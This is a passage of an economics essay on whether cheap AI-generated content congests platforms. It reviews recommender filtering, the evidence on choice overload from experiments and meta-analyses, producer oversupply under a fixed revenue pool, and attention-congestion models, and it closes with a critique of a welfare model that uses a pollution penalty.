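### How fast recommenders would have to improve

One objection is that recommenders keep improving. *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (2024) reports large gains in likes per impression for videos with under 10,000 impressions, achieved by choosing better which videos to test. Google also no longer needs to test every item equally. *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts whether an item will take off after a given amount of test traffic. Given one item that will and one that won't, the model ranks them correctly 96% of the time. When uploads grow faster than traffic, the system cuts test views for the least promising items.

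That accuracy is close to the example's, where a recommender with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 would rank about 96.5% of such pairs correctly if scores follow bell curves. The comparison is loose because Google's model predicts whether the main recommender will pick up an item, not whether the item is worth anyone's time, and because its accuracy relies partly on reactions from test viewers.

To keep precision constant, a/b must grow as fast as L/H. If a stays fixed and poor content doubles every year relative to good content, the share of poor items that get through must halve every year. The evidence needed to judge each item grows much more slowly than the amount of poor content. If scores follow a bell curve and are built up from independent observations, keeping a at 0.9 and precision at 90% takes about twice as much evidence per item when poor content grows tenfold, and about three times as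 much when it grows a hundredfold.

If the evidence comes from test views, the total number of test views still has to grow at least as fast as the number of uploads. Testing in rounds saves views by dropping poor items early, but every upload needs a first round. An AI model that examines the content itself uses computing power instead of attention, so it could in principle keep up with uploads. Recommenders already do some of this. The system that Wang, Lu and colleagues tested uses an item's features to predict who will like it before anyone has watched it.

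A producer with a good copy of the platform's filter could also use AI to generate drafts until one passed, and upload only that one. If a share b of poor drafts pass, this takes 1/b drafts on average. Cutting b from 0.1 to 0.001 would raise the average from ten drafts to a thousand. That might be a serious deterrent for video, but a thousand songs at a tenth of a cent each would cost only a dollar.

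## Overload in the consumer's mind: what choice experiments support

Unlike congestion, overload is a psychological claim that extra options harm people even when they could have ignored them. People who argue that a growing catalogue causes overload usually assume that comparing more options takes more effort, that this effort leads to worse choices or makes choosing less enjoyable, and that a larger catalogue puts more options in front of people. There is good evidence that larger sets take more effort, but mixed evidence that the effort does harm. Most feeds don't show people more options when the catalogue grows.

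### More mistakes, but better options

People take longer to respond when they have more options, a pattern known as Hick's law. *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets* also cites experiments in which choices became more random as the set grew. According to *Candidate Set Size and Voting Behavior* (2026), a paper on ballot length, people with limited mental resources may also simplify how they decide when the list is longer.

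Mistakes alone don't make a larger set worse, because the best option in a larger set is usually better. Suppose each of n options is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, and a consumer picks the best one with probability p and otherwise takes one at random. On average she gets

p × n/(n + 1) + (1 − p)/2.

If a consumer picks the best of 6 options with probability p = 90%, she gets 0.82. With 24 options she does better than that unless p falls below about 70%. But if the set grows from 1,000 options to a million, a fall in p from 90% to 89.8% would cancel the whole gain. So when content is already saturated, even very slight overload makes extra items harmful, provided that people face the whole set.

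The formula leaves out the time and stress of choosing, but also people's ability to protect themselves from overload. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, cite ample evidence that people use shortcuts, such as taking the first option that is good enough. They also note that Jacoby, who first proposed the information overload hypothesis, later concluded that in most real situations people stop far short of overloading themselves.

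### The jam experiment and its replications

Iyengar and Lepper (2000) ran the best-known experiment on choice overload. In an upscale grocery store, they set up a tasting table with either 6 or 24 exotic jams and gave everyone who approached it a coupon for $1 off any jam of that brand. More shoppers came to the table when it had 24 jams, but only 3% of those shoppers used the coupon, compared with 30% of those who saw 6.

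In another experiment, the same researchers had people choose from either 6 or 30 chocolates. Those with 30 found choosing more enjoyable, but also more difficult and frustrating. They rated the chocolate they picked at 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 in the other group. When paid for taking part, 12% of them took a box of chocolates instead of money, compared with 48% of those with 6.

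The chocolate ratings are better evidence of harm than the jam sales, because a shopper who leaves without jam still has her money and can come back another day. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) argues that a change in what people choose from a bigger menu counts as overload only if it leaves them worse off, and shows that patterns researchers often take for overload can arise without overload.

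The results have not replicated well. Scheibehenne's dissertation, *The Effect of Having Too Much Choice*, reports three replications, with 850 participants in total, that found no effect of too much choice. The largest repeated the jam experiment with 504 people in a German supermarket.

Scheibehenne and his co-authors then combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. The small sets had 7 options on average and the large ones had 34. They measured the effect as the difference between the two groups divided by the spread of people's responses, with positive numbers indicating overload. The jam and chocolate experiments had effects of 0.77 and 0.88. The average over all 63 comparisons was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12. Reported overload was stronger in journal articles than in unpublished work, and in earlier experiments than in later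 ones, as one would expect if striking results were easier to publish at first.

Evidence from shops is also mixed. When retailers cut their product ranges, sales sometimes rose but often fell or stayed the same.

Few of the experiments involved anything like the content on a platform. In two, people chose classical music from 6 or 30 options, with effects of −0.17 and −0.05. In another, they chose magazines from 4 or 20 options, with an effect of −0.43. All three suggest that more choice is better, but they had only 215 participants in total.

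### When more options do harm

An average near zero can hide harm in some settings and benefits in others. Scheibehenne and colleagues' estimate of the variance between experiments implies that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.35, which is large next to their average of 0.02. A few extreme results account for much of this variation. Without the six highest and six lowest effects, the share of the variation that reflects real differences between experiments fell from 68% to 22%.

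Some researchers varied the conditions within a single experiment. These are three of the pairs of results in the meta-analysis:

| What people chose | Condition | Effect (positive means overload) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chocolates, 4 or 16 | Had an ideal chocolate in mind | −0.36 |
| | Had no ideal in mind | 0.72 |
| Pencils, 6 or 30 | Described by one attribute | −0.12 |
| | Described by six attributes | 0.81 |
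| Chocolates, 6 or 30 | No time pressure | 0.08 |
| | Time pressure | 1.21 |

The differences are striking, but the groups were small, with 21 people in each of the last two rows. Across the whole meta-analysis, people with expertise or clear preferences benefited from more options, but Scheibehenne and colleagues found no set of conditions that reliably produced overload.

Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, found more support for overload, using 99 observations and 7,202 participants. Overload was more likely when the options were hard to compare, when the decision was difficult (for instance because time was short), when people were unsure what they liked, and when they mainly wanted to save effort. The overall effect was significant after accounting for these conditions.

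The two meta-analyses disagree less than it seems. Their averages depend on which experiments researchers chose to run, so neither shows how often people suffer from overload in daily life. In both papers, the number of options alone is a poor predictor of overload.

It is less clear why overload occurs. If the effort of comparing options causes it, making comparisons easier should reduce it. *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload* tested this in two experiments with sets of 6, 12, 16 and 24 options, recording brain activity and eye movements. One experiment made choosing less demanding by filling the sets with attractive options, and the other by changing how people decided. Neither change reduced overload. The researchers attribute this to people conserving effort rather than running out of it.

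Most of the conditions that favour overload are weak in a feed of short videos. The viewer sees one video at a time and decides only whether to keep watching, and a bad choice wastes a few seconds. Choosing a film for a family evening is more like the experiments that found overload, because there are many attributes to compare, time is limited, and whoever picks may have to defend the choice. Scheibehenne and colleagues mention an earlier experiment of theirs in which too many options had an effect when people knew they would have to justify their decision.

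### Longer lists of recommendations

The best evidence of overload from a recommender comes from Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. *The choice overload effect in online recommender systems* (Long, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment there with 1.6 million consumers. UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers* describes the design. When a customer asked a seller about a product but bought nothing within five minutes, an automated system sent a message recommending one to four products. The first was always the product the customer had asked about, and an algorithm chose similar products for the rest.

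Customers were most likely to buy something when the message had two products, and less likely with three or four. Up to 64% of the drop came from fewer people clicking on any product. Those who were put off gave up before looking at the options in detail, perhaps because they expected choosing to be a chore or feared regretting their choice. A longer message may also have looked more like an advertisement. The drop was larger for expensive products and during the working week, and smaller for clothing.

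This is much stronger evidence than a tasting table, because the sample was larger and the customers were spending their own money. But the outcome measured was purchases, which matter more to the seller than to the customer. A customer who ignores a message about a camera may be no worse off.

Two other recent experiments found that people benefited from having more options. Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri (2025), in *Let Me Think About It*, gave more than 2,248 people £2.50 each, which they could keep or donate to British charities. Offering more charities increased donations and improved donors' experience. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which guards against picking favourable results afterwards. They call their finding "choice deprivation", meaning that people suffered from having too few options.

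In *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions*, people who could choose from 4 or 16 mental health exercises were more likely to do an exercise, and more satisfied with their decision, than people offered only one. This comparison shows that some choice is better than none, but it provides little evidence about how much choice is too much.

### A larger catalogue is not a longer list

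All these experiments changed the number of options that people saw. In the Alibaba experiment, the platform's catalogue was the same whether a customer's message showed one product or four. The jam experiment had a similar design, though people seldom describe it this way. The coupon was valid for any jam of the brand, so shoppers at both tables could buy from the same range. The table corresponds to a platform's feed and the store's shelves to its catalogue, so the experiment varied the feed while keeping the catalogue fixed.

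A feed that shows ten items from a catalogue of a million will still show ten if the catalogue grows to a hundred million. The consumer compares no more options than before, so this evidence gives no reason to expect her to be more overloaded. Her ten items may well be worse because the recommender lets through more poor content, but that is an effect of congestion rather than of overload in her mind.

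Growing the catalogue doesn't give people a longer feed in practice, even though they can keep scrolling, because a million videos was already more than anyone could scroll through. They may scroll further if the items get worse, but then congestion is the cause.

Another objection is that people know how much they are not seeing. Someone who believes the perfect song is among a hundred million may expect more from her feed and be more disappointed by it. Higher expectations and regret about rejected options are two proposed explanations for overload, and neither strictly requires a long list on the screen. None of the experiments above tested this directly by giving two groups identical feeds and telling one group that its items came from a catalogue a hundred times larger than the other group's.

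Research on perception suggests that the effect would be small. Academy of Marketing Science's *What Drives Perceived Variety* summarises Victor Mejía's 2025 meta-analysis of experiments on how varied a product range seems to customers. Each extra item adds less than the last to the impression of variety. People easily notice a change from 5 items to 10, but not one from 150 to 160. They could see these products, and it would be surprising if they were more sensitive to the size of a catalogue they never see in full.

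Online shoppers also seem to consider only a few of the available products. A Centre for Economic Policy Research column reports that recommending a product makes shoppers more likely to consider it, but does not otherwise affect which product they choose. A recommender can therefore keep the set of products people compare small, however many are available.

For these reasons, if consumers see only a feed of fixed length, choice experiments do not justify a pollution penalty, which some models subtract from consumers' utility as the volume of AI content grows. The penalty would need evidence of congestion or of a dislike of AI content itself.

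### Where people do face the volume

Some services pass all extra content on to people, as an email inbox does with every message that gets past the spam filter. If each message takes 15 seconds to deal with, going from 40 messages a day to 400 raises the time spent each day from 10 minutes to 100. Unranked lists of new releases are worse. At two seconds a title, reading through a list of the 90,000 AI tracks that Deezer was receiving each day by June 2026 would take 50 hours.

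Early Twitter was another example, because it showed people the posts of every account they followed, newest first. Gomez-Rodriguez, Gummadi and Schölkopf (2014), in *Quantifying Information Overload in Social Media and its Impact on Social Contagions*, used data on when users received and forwarded tweets to estimate how they worked through their feeds. They found evidence of limits on how much users could process, and many users received more than that. How readily someone took up a new idea or product depended heavily on how fast tweets reached them.

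The study is now mainly of historical interest, since the large platforms have moved to ranked feeds. It is also only indirect evidence of overload in the sense used here. Suppose a user reads 200 tweets a day and forwards two of them. If the number she receives rises from 200 to 1,000 a day, but she still reads 200 and forwards two, the share of incoming tweets she forwards falls from 1% to 0.2%. Her judgement is no worse, but she misses 800 tweets, including any good ones among them. To show overload, one would need evidence that she chose worse among the tweets she read, or enjoyed them less.

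Gomez-Rodriguez and his co-authors also found that the most active and popular users were often overloaded. These users could have unfollowed accounts to reduce the flow, so they may have been content to miss most of what they received. *The Effects of Information Overload on Online Conversation Dynamics* (2019) found that overloaded users receive larger and more viral chains of posts but cannot take part in them at the same rate.

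Search results fall between an inbox and a feed in how much of the volume people face. A search may match ten thousand books, but most people look only at the first page or two, so they depend on how well the site ranks the matches. If it ranks them badly, people have to look through more of the results themselves.

Catalogue growth could also make a page harder to choose from without making it longer. If AI producers upload many imitations of whatever is popular, a search might return ten very similar books with no obvious best one. None of the experiments above tested this directly. Growth could also make choosing easier while making the page worse, for example if nine of the ten books are plainly bad.

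Shortening the page therefore does not always help. It may help when most options are good and hard to tell apart, but when quality is low and uneven, a longer list gives people a better chance of finding something they like. If only 5% of items are worth having, a page of thirty contains at least one 79% of the time, compared with 40% for a page of ten.

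## Attention as a shared resource: why producers supply too much

In most markets, firms stop making a product once buyers no longer want more of it. But content platforms pay producers for views, and a new item can take views from other items even if it adds nothing for consumers. Producers may therefore keep uploading long after the catalogue is saturated, and even after congestion has made extra items harmful.

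### Sharing a fixed pool of revenue

Suppose a platform pays producers R dollars a month in total, in proportion to views. Each item costs c dollars to make and earns only in the month it comes out. If there are n items of equal appeal, each earns R/n. Adding an item is profitable while R/n is above c and loses money once it is below, so producers enter until

n = R/c.

Here is the formula worked for a pool of $1 million and an audience that watches 10 million items a month:

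| Cost per item | Number of items | Total spent on production | Views per item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | 10,000 | $1 million | 1,000 |
| $10 | 100,000 | $1 million | 100 |
| $1 | 1,000,000 | $1 million | 10 |

When the cost of making an item falls a hundredfold, producers make a hundred times as many items. Total attention is unchanged, so each item gets a hundredth of the audience. Producers as a group save nothing, because they spend the whole pool whatever an item costs. In the bottom row, a creator whose items still cost $100 to make would lose $99 on each.

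Because a few items take most of the views, the formula applies to a producer's expected revenue. The pool can also grow if new content leads people to watch more or to subscribe. It is closest to fixed where people have little attention left to give. Musicians have complained about this effect. *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) mentions that Universal Music Group pulled its songs from TikTok and accused it of letting AI-generated recordings dilute the royalty pool.

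In the earlier example, a listener has time for ten songs, each worth between 0 and 1 to her, and the recommender sorts perfectly. If filling one slot with a perfect song is worth $1 million a month across all listeners, listening is worth at most $10 million a month. Going from 10,000 songs to a million then raises the value of listening by about $5,400 a month. Total production costs are $1 million either way, so society gains only that $5,400 from a hundredfold fall in the cost per song.

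Society could have gained far more. When songs cost $1 each, the best number of songs is about 7,400, which would leave society about $985,000 a month better off than free entry does. When they cost $100 each, the best number is about 740. Free entry leads to about 13 times the best number of songs at $100 each, and about 135 times the best number at $1 each.

The size of the overshoot depends on how worth varies across items. Under perfect sorting, a hundredfold fall in cost has these effects:

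| How worth varies across items | Value of one more item falls in proportion to | Growth in the best number of items | Growth under free entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 1/n² | 10 times | 100 times |
| Exponential | 1/n | 100 times | 100 times |
| Pareto, with exponent 2 | 1/√n | 10,000 times | 100 times |

Cheap production does not always lead to too much content. In the Pareto case, where a rare item can be worth hundreds of ordinary ones, the best number of items eventually exceeds the number that producers supply. Congestion makes oversupply more likely, because every extra item then does some harm, which the table does not include.

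### Business stealing against variety

Mankiw and Whinston (1986) give the general version of this argument in *Free entry and social inefficiency*. In their model, each firm pays a set-up cost to enter a market and then competes. Mankiw and Whinston ask whether more firms enter than a planner would choose if the planner could limit entry but not control what firms do afterwards.

When one more firm enters, the total benefit to society changes by

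the entrant's profit − the value of the sales that other firms lose + the value of variety that the entrant doesn't capture.

The entrant considers only the first term and ignores the second, business stealing, which counts the sales other firms lose to it. Each lost sale is valued at its price minus the cost of supplying it, because that is what society gained from the sale. If firms sell identical products above cost, and each sells less when another enters, the third term is zero and too many firms enter. The exception arises because firms come in whole numbers, so entry can also fall short, but never by more than one firm. Business stealing is especially strong for digital content. Showing a video to one more person costs almost nothing, so nearly all the revenue from a stolen view is a loss to another producer.

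The excess can be large, but the harm it causes shrinks as set-up costs fall. In one of Mankiw and Whinston's examples, seven firms enter when three would be best, and the loss is 7.8% of the market's potential value. With lower set-up costs, 26 firms enter when eight would be best, but the loss is only 3.8%. They prove that the loss approaches zero as set-up costs do, provided that competition drives prices down to the cost of supplying one more unit.

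That result holds only if competition shrinks the profits available to entrants. Otherwise, the loss can remain large even though AI cuts the cost of entry to almost nothing. Mankiw and Whinston illustrate this with firms that act as a cartel, keeping total sales and prices the same however many of them there are. Firms then enter until set-up costs have used up all the cartel's profits, and the loss stays at about half of the market's potential value even when each firm's set-up cost is tiny. A fixed revenue pool works in much the same way. More uploads don't reduce what advertisers and subscribers pay in total, so producers always have the same $1 million a month to compete for.

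The third term can reverse the conclusion. The only good videos about repairing accordions may be worth a great deal to a few thousand people but earn very little from advertisements. If viewers would gain $2,000 from a video that costs $500 to make and earns $100, nobody will make it for the money. Mankiw and Whinston show that variety always outweighs business stealing under one standard description of consumers' tastes, so too few firms enter, but that business stealing always outweighs variety under another. Theory alone therefore can't settle whether producers supply too much.

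Roughly speaking, business stealing outweighs the benefit of variety when items are close substitutes, when viewers' time is already full, and when producers can earn a good return on content that viewers hardly value. The benefit of variety is larger when tastes differ widely and producers earn much less than their work is worth to viewers. Too few producers can also enter because a newcomer brings business to others, as when a hit song creates an audience for a whole genre. *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (2014) confirms that too few firms always enter when competitors increase each other's sales this way.

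A platform may have too much of some content and too little of other content at the same time. Because it pays for views regardless of how much viewers benefit from them, it can attract a million near-copies of popular songs while too few people make expensive or unusual ones. Counting uploads would reveal the excess but not the shortage.

### Messages that compete to be read

Economists developed much of the theory of shared attention in work on advertising, junk mail and spam. A consumer's attention resembles a common pasture because each sender gains from using it but bears little of the loss from using it up.

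Van Zandt (2004), in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, considers senders who choose whom to write to. Each recipient can take in only a fixed number of messages and is worth more to some senders than to others. For example, a bicycle shop and a piano shop can each write to a cyclist and a pianist, who each have time to read only one message. A shop earns $10 on average if its natural customer reads its message and $2 if the other person does.

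If a message costs 10 cents, both shops write to both people, because a 50% chance of earning $2 is worth more than 10 cents. Each message has a 50% chance of being read, so each shop makes $5 + $1 − $0.20 = $5.80. If a message costs $1.50, each shop writes only to its natural customer, because a 50% chance of earning $2 is worth less than the message costs. That customer is certain to read the message, so each shop makes $10 − $1.50 = $8.50. Both shops are better off even though they pay fifteen times as much per message, and both customers read the message that suits them.

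The higher price works because it shifts screening from readers to senders, who know what is in their messages. Uploaders can't improve the match in the same way, because the recommender usually chooses who sees their work. But they also know things that the platform has to find out. Someone who generates a thousand songs in an afternoon without listening to them knows that the songs are unchecked, while the platform may need thousands of trial listens to find out how good they are.

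In Van Zandt's model, people read the same number of messages however poor the messages are. Anderson and de Palma (2003), in *Information Congestion*, a paper they published in 2009, let people choose how many to read. Senders differ in how much they earn when someone reads their message. The reader can't tell messages apart before opening them, so she opens some at random. The last sender to find it worthwhile is the one for whom

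(messages read / messages sent) × profit from a message that is read = cost of sending.

Suppose 1,000 firms could each send a consumer one letter, and she opens 100. The most profitable firm earns $1 if she opens its letter, and the others' earnings fall evenly from there to zero. The formula then gives:

| Cost of a letter | Letters sent | Share opened | Average earnings from an opened letter |
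| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 cents | 200 | 50% | 90 cents |
| 10 cents | 500 | 20% | 75 cents |
| 1 cent | 909 | 11% | 55 cents |

When sending letters gets cheaper, less profitable senders join in, and their letters crowd out the others. If the letters that earn firms the most are also the most useful to the recipient, the average letter becomes less worth opening, and she may open fewer. If she cuts back to 50, the number of letters sent at one cent each falls only to 833, so she opens 6% of them. Raising the cost of sending can therefore lead people to read more messages, because the average message is better.

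Anderson and de Palma list four losses from congestion. Senders pay for messages that nobody reads, consumers spend effort on messages they don't want, consumers miss some messages they would have wanted, and the senders of those missed messages lose the profit. As an example of the first loss, Americans threw away nearly half of their bulk mail unopened when Anderson and de Palma were writing.

Senders can supply too many messages or too few, because they ignore both the harm they do to other senders and the benefit to readers. Readers ignore the profits that senders would make from more reading. Hefti and Heinke (2015) review this research in *On the economics of superabundant information and scarce attention* and explain how these effects balance. If people read everything they receive, there are too few messages. If messages are cheap to send and people leave many unread, the best outcome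 has fewer senders and more reading. If messages are expensive, more sending and more reading may be best even when some messages go unread. The argument that supply is excessive is therefore strongest when production is cheap, as it is with generative AI.

The wrong messages may also get through. A firm decides whether to send a message based on its own profit, so if misleading offers earn more than honest ones, making messages cheaper to send won't necessarily drive out the misleading ones. The same is true of videos that attract clicks but disappoint viewers.

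Unlike a mailbox, a platform has an owner who can ration access to it. Hefti and Heinke explain that in this model a monopolist charging for access would set a price at which people read every message sent, because it could then charge each sender more and would avoid the cost of carrying unread messages. Content platforms mostly let people upload for free and leave the rationing to the recommender. Recommenders avoid the random opening of messages that Anderson and de Palma assume, but only as well as they can tell good items from poor ones.

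### A ceiling that moves with costs

In *Competition for attention in the Information (overload) Age*, Anderson and de Palma (2012) present a later model in which the total volume of advertising reaches an upper limit as more industries advertise. This result alone does not show that a flood of content will stop by itself.

In this model, each industry has many firms selling the same product. A consumer reads a fixed number of advertisements, a, chosen at random, and buys each product from the cheapest seller she has seen. A firm that charges the highest price she would accept makes a sale only if she reads its advertisement and none from its competitors. Firms enter until this firm just breaks even. With S equally profitable industries, Hefti and Heinke's version of the break-even condition gives

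total advertisements = a × (profit from a sale at the highest price / cost of an advertisement) × (1 − 1/S)^(a−1).

The last factor is the chance that none of the other advertisements she reads comes from the same industry. Suppose she reads ten advertisements, a sale at the highest price yields $1, and an advertisement costs one cent per person. With 10 industries there are 387 advertisements, and with 100 industries there are 914. The total approaches 1,000 as the number of industries grows, but never exceeds it.

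This ceiling is again R/c. Ten advertisements can yield at most $10 in profit, and $10 divided by a cost of one cent per advertisement is 1,000. If that cost halves, the ceiling doubles. The ceiling therefore limits volume while costs stay the same, but a technology that cuts costs a hundredfold also raises the ceiling a hundredfold.

Anderson and de Palma conclude that there is too much advertising overall, although each industry's share of it is the right size. If each person reads ten advertisements whether firms send 100 or 1,000, most of the money spent on sending 1,000 is wasted. They also find that advertising peaks when people pay a moderate amount of attention. With 10 industries, their formula gives 180 advertisements if each person reads two, 387 if each reads ten and 141 if each reads thirty. Advertising falls at high levels of attention because people who read many advertisements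 usually find a cheaper seller, which makes it pointless to advertise a high price. This effect should matter little for free videos and songs, because their makers don't compete on price.

### Why Falkinger finds a gain

Falkinger finds that people are better off when attention is scarce, which may seem to contradict these models. His result follows mainly from his assumptions that consumers like variety, that all products are equally good, and that each person can notice only a limited number of them. A person's wellbeing therefore rises with the number of products she notices until she reaches her limit.

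Suppose a consumer can notice at most 100 products, and her wellbeing grows with the square root of the number she notices, which Falkinger's formula allows. An economy that brings 25 products to her notice is poor in information, and one that offers 100 or more makes her twice as well off. Going from 100 products to a million doesn't help her further, because she still notices only 100. Falkinger's result is therefore compatible with saturation, and a platform with billions of videos passed the saturation point long ago.

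A planner could bring a further gain by stopping firms from competing wastefully for attention. In the square-root case, this could make consumers 25% better off if firms send twice as many signals as people can fully take in. The gain approaches 50% as the volume of signals grows, but can't exceed that because firms can't spend more on signals than they earn. The same waste occurs in the revenue pool, where competition uses up everything producers could gain.

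If products differ in quality, scarce attention could also leave people worse off than before. Falkinger points out that people notice the products with the strongest signals, which aren't necessarily the best. Suppose half of the 100 products a consumer notices are worthless. She would be only about 71% as well off as with 100 good ones, and worse off than in an economy that offered just 60 products, all of them good.

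Hefti and Heinke describe a model of Hefti's in which more variety harms consumers even though no product is worthless. Consumers' tastes lie on a circle with a circumference of 1, products are spaced evenly along it, and each consumer picks the closest product she notices. If she can notice ten products and only ten exist, her choice is on average 0.025 from her ideal. If more exist, she notices a random ten, which can leave a wide gap around her taste. The average distance rises to 0.035 with 20 products and 0.043 with 100.

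This result, like Kuksov and Villas-Boas's, is weakened by its assumption that products are evenly spaced. If the original ten were at random positions, the average distance would already have been about 0.045, and adding more products at random would not have changed it. So the harm Hefti finds would matter most where extra content buries a carefully chosen selection, such as a small label's catalogue.

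### When creators and audiences both adapt

The models so far treat each item's quality as fixed. *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity*, from February 2026, lets creators choose how much effort to put in and viewers choose how selective to be. Creators earn the same for every view, but high-effort items cost more to make. Passive viewers watch items at random, while selective viewers spend extra time and effort to watch high-effort items first. Over time, creators and viewers each copy whichever behaviour is more successful within their own group.

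Effort brings in extra views only if some viewers are selective, and selectivity helps viewers only if there are both good items to find and poor ones to avoid. High-effort content can survive only if

m × σ × (1 − σ) × (b_H − b_L) > c_A.

Here m is the number of items, one from each creator, and σ is the share of them that a viewer has time to watch. b_H and b_L are what a viewer gets from a high-effort and a low-effort item, and c_A is the cost of being selective. The left-hand side is the most a viewer could gain from being selective, which happens when there are just enough high-effort items to fill her time. If that gain is less than c_A, no viewer has a reason to stay selective, and creators then have no reason to make an effort.

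The outcome falls into one of three regimes, which the paper illustrates with invented numbers:

- **Collapse.** With 20 items, half of which a viewer can watch, and an extra benefit of 1 from each high-effort item, selectivity is worth at most 5. If it costs 10, all viewers become passive and all creators stop making an effort.
- **Boundary.** Selectivity is worth its cost, but effort pays poorly. In the paper's example, all viewers are selective and 60% of creators make an effort.
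- **Coexistence.** Effort pays well, and selective and passive viewers exist side by side. With 20 items, an extra benefit of 3 and a selectivity cost of 2, about 93% of creators make an effort even though only about 4% of viewers are selective.

The last example is encouraging because a few choosy viewers sustain quality for everyone else, and quality recovers if it slips a little. But quality can still collapse in all three regimes if effort and selectivity both start low enough. The risk is greatest in the boundary regime, which persists only if both are already fairly high.

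The paper suggests, as a tentative interpretation, that generative AI could push platforms towards collapse by making good items harder to identify, which would raise c_A. Its model has no AI producers and a fixed number of creators, so it does not show that a larger volume of content makes selectivity more costly.

In fact, volume alone does no harm to viewers in the model's stable high-quality outcomes. The paper assumes that viewers watch a fixed share of all items, which would mean watching more as the catalogue grows. Suppose instead that a viewer has time for ten items, however many there are. With the other numbers from the coexistence example, the model's formulas give:

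| Items | High-effort items | Selective viewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 19 | 4% |
| 100 | 93 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 100% |
| 100,000 | 500 | 100% |

The share of good items falls from 93% to 0.5%, but viewers respond by becoming selective. What a viewer gets from her ten items, minus any effort spent selecting them, is the same in every row. That would change only if being selective took more effort or the system collapsed. With a large catalogue, the effort required would have to rise about fifteenfold, from 2 to nearly 30, to make collapse inevitable.

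Whether such a rise is plausible depends on whether the user or a recommender selects the items. For each good item she finds, a user searching by hand would have to look at about one item in the first row and about 200 in the last, so her effort could easily rise more than fifteenfold. If a recommender recognised the 500 good items, her effort need not rise at all.

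## How models treat the entry of AI producers

Some models that include AI producers subtract a pollution penalty from consumers' utility. Others describe how people find content, which lets the modeller derive whether AI entry makes that harder. A penalty is easier to handle mathematically, but a model that uses one cannot show whether AI content does harm, because the modeller chooses the size of the harm.

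### A penalty that grows with AI volume

*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, by Yukun Zhang and Tianyang Zhang, uses a penalty. In their model, a consumer who buys an item of quality q at price p gets

θq − p − β ln(1 + ηD).

Here θ is how much the consumer cares about quality, D is the volume of AI content, β is how strongly that volume bothers her, and η is a scaling factor. Her payoff is zero if she buys nothing. The penalty applies to everyone who buys anything, including people who buy only human-made content, and it does not depend on the quality of the AI content.

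In the model, the benefits of AI come mainly from lower prices. An AI item costs 5% as much to make as a human one, but its quality can't exceed 65% of the best human quality. Cheap AI content attracts people who would not pay human creators' prices, and competition makes human creators charge less.

The model also predicts a gap in quality just above the best that AI can produce. Suppose an item of quality q costs q² to make by hand and 0.05q + 0.10 to make with AI, which can reach a quality of at most 0.65. An AI item at that limit costs about 0.13, while a handmade item of quality 0.70 costs 0.49. Few buyers will pay that much more for such a small improvement, so human creators either make something much better or stop working by hand.

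As AI content expands, total welfare (consumer surplus plus producers' profits) can rise and then fall in an inverted U. In the paper's charts, welfare rises throughout when β is 0.5. The curve bends downward as β increases, and when β is 2.5 or more, welfare falls steeply as AI content expands further. The baseline value is 2.0, which the paper's parameter list describes as "calibrated to produce Inverted-U welfare". The inverted U at the baseline is therefore an assumption, not evidence that real platforms have such a peak.

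The choice of β can produce almost any result. To see this, subtract the same penalty from the appeal of every item in the plain logit model. Suppose a platform has nine human-made items and adds AI items, all with δ = 0 before the penalty, and that η is 0.01. Consumer surplus is then:

| AI items | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 4.36 | 4.02 | 3.34 |
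| 1,000 | 5.72 | 4.53 | 2.23 |
| 10,000 | 6.90 | 4.61 | 0.68 |

Surplus keeps growing if β is 0.5, levels off if it is 1, and peaks at about 82 AI items if it is 2. The paper does not measure β, so it does not show which case resembles a real platform.

On a free platform, the surplus of a consumer who already enjoys human-made items would fall from the first AI item onwards. Prices can't fall below zero, so she gains nothing from lower-quality AI items but still incurs the overload penalty. The consumer side of the model would therefore not produce an inverted U.

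The paper defines D as the quantity of producers who adopt AI, but also uses it for AI content's share of the market. These can be very different, and the size of the penalty depends on which one is used. On Deezer, AI tracks make up roughly half of uploads but roughly 2% of listening. If η is 1, the penalty is about 20 times larger when D is 50% than when it is 2%.

### What the logarithm implies

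Because the penalty is logarithmic, the first AI items do the most harm. With β = 2 and η = 0.001, the first thousand AI items lower each buyer's utility by 1.39, while going from 99,000 items to 100,000 lowers it by only 0.02. Welfare in this model eventually falls because the benefit of each additional item shrinks faster than the harm it does. People who talk about a limit usually picture the opposite, a platform that works well up to some volume of content and poorly beyond it.

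The logarithm also makes the benefit of deleting AI items look small. With 100,000 of them on the platform, deleting half would undo only about 15% of the loss.

Under other mechanisms, the harm grows differently as poor items are added. If people search by hand, each extra poor item adds the same amount to the expected effort of finding a good one. In Zou and Xu's simulation of trial viewing, the harm is small at first and then grows quickly.

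There is one case in which congestion does lead to a logarithm. Take the earlier formula for feed precision, aH/(aH + bL), and suppose that AI producers supply all the poor items, so that L = D. Precision is then

1 / (1 + ηD), with η = b/(aH).

If a consumer's utility is the logarithm of the number of good items in her feed, she loses exactly ln(1 + ηD), which is the penalty with β = 1. But η now depends on a and b, the shares of good and poor items that the recommender lets through. If the recommender let through 0.1% of poor items instead of 10%, it would take a hundred times as many AI items to cause the same loss. The loss would also disappear if the AI items were as good as the rest, whereas the penalty in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* stays the same however good they become.

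### Checking the baseline gain

Despite the penalty, the paper reports large gains from AI in its baseline comparison:

| | Before AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price of human-made content | 2.32 | 2.00 |
| Price of AI content | – | 1.10 |
| Consumers buying human-made content | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Consumers buying AI content | – | 35.4% |
| Consumer surplus | 0.132 | 0.558 |
| Total welfare | 0.264 | 0.952 |

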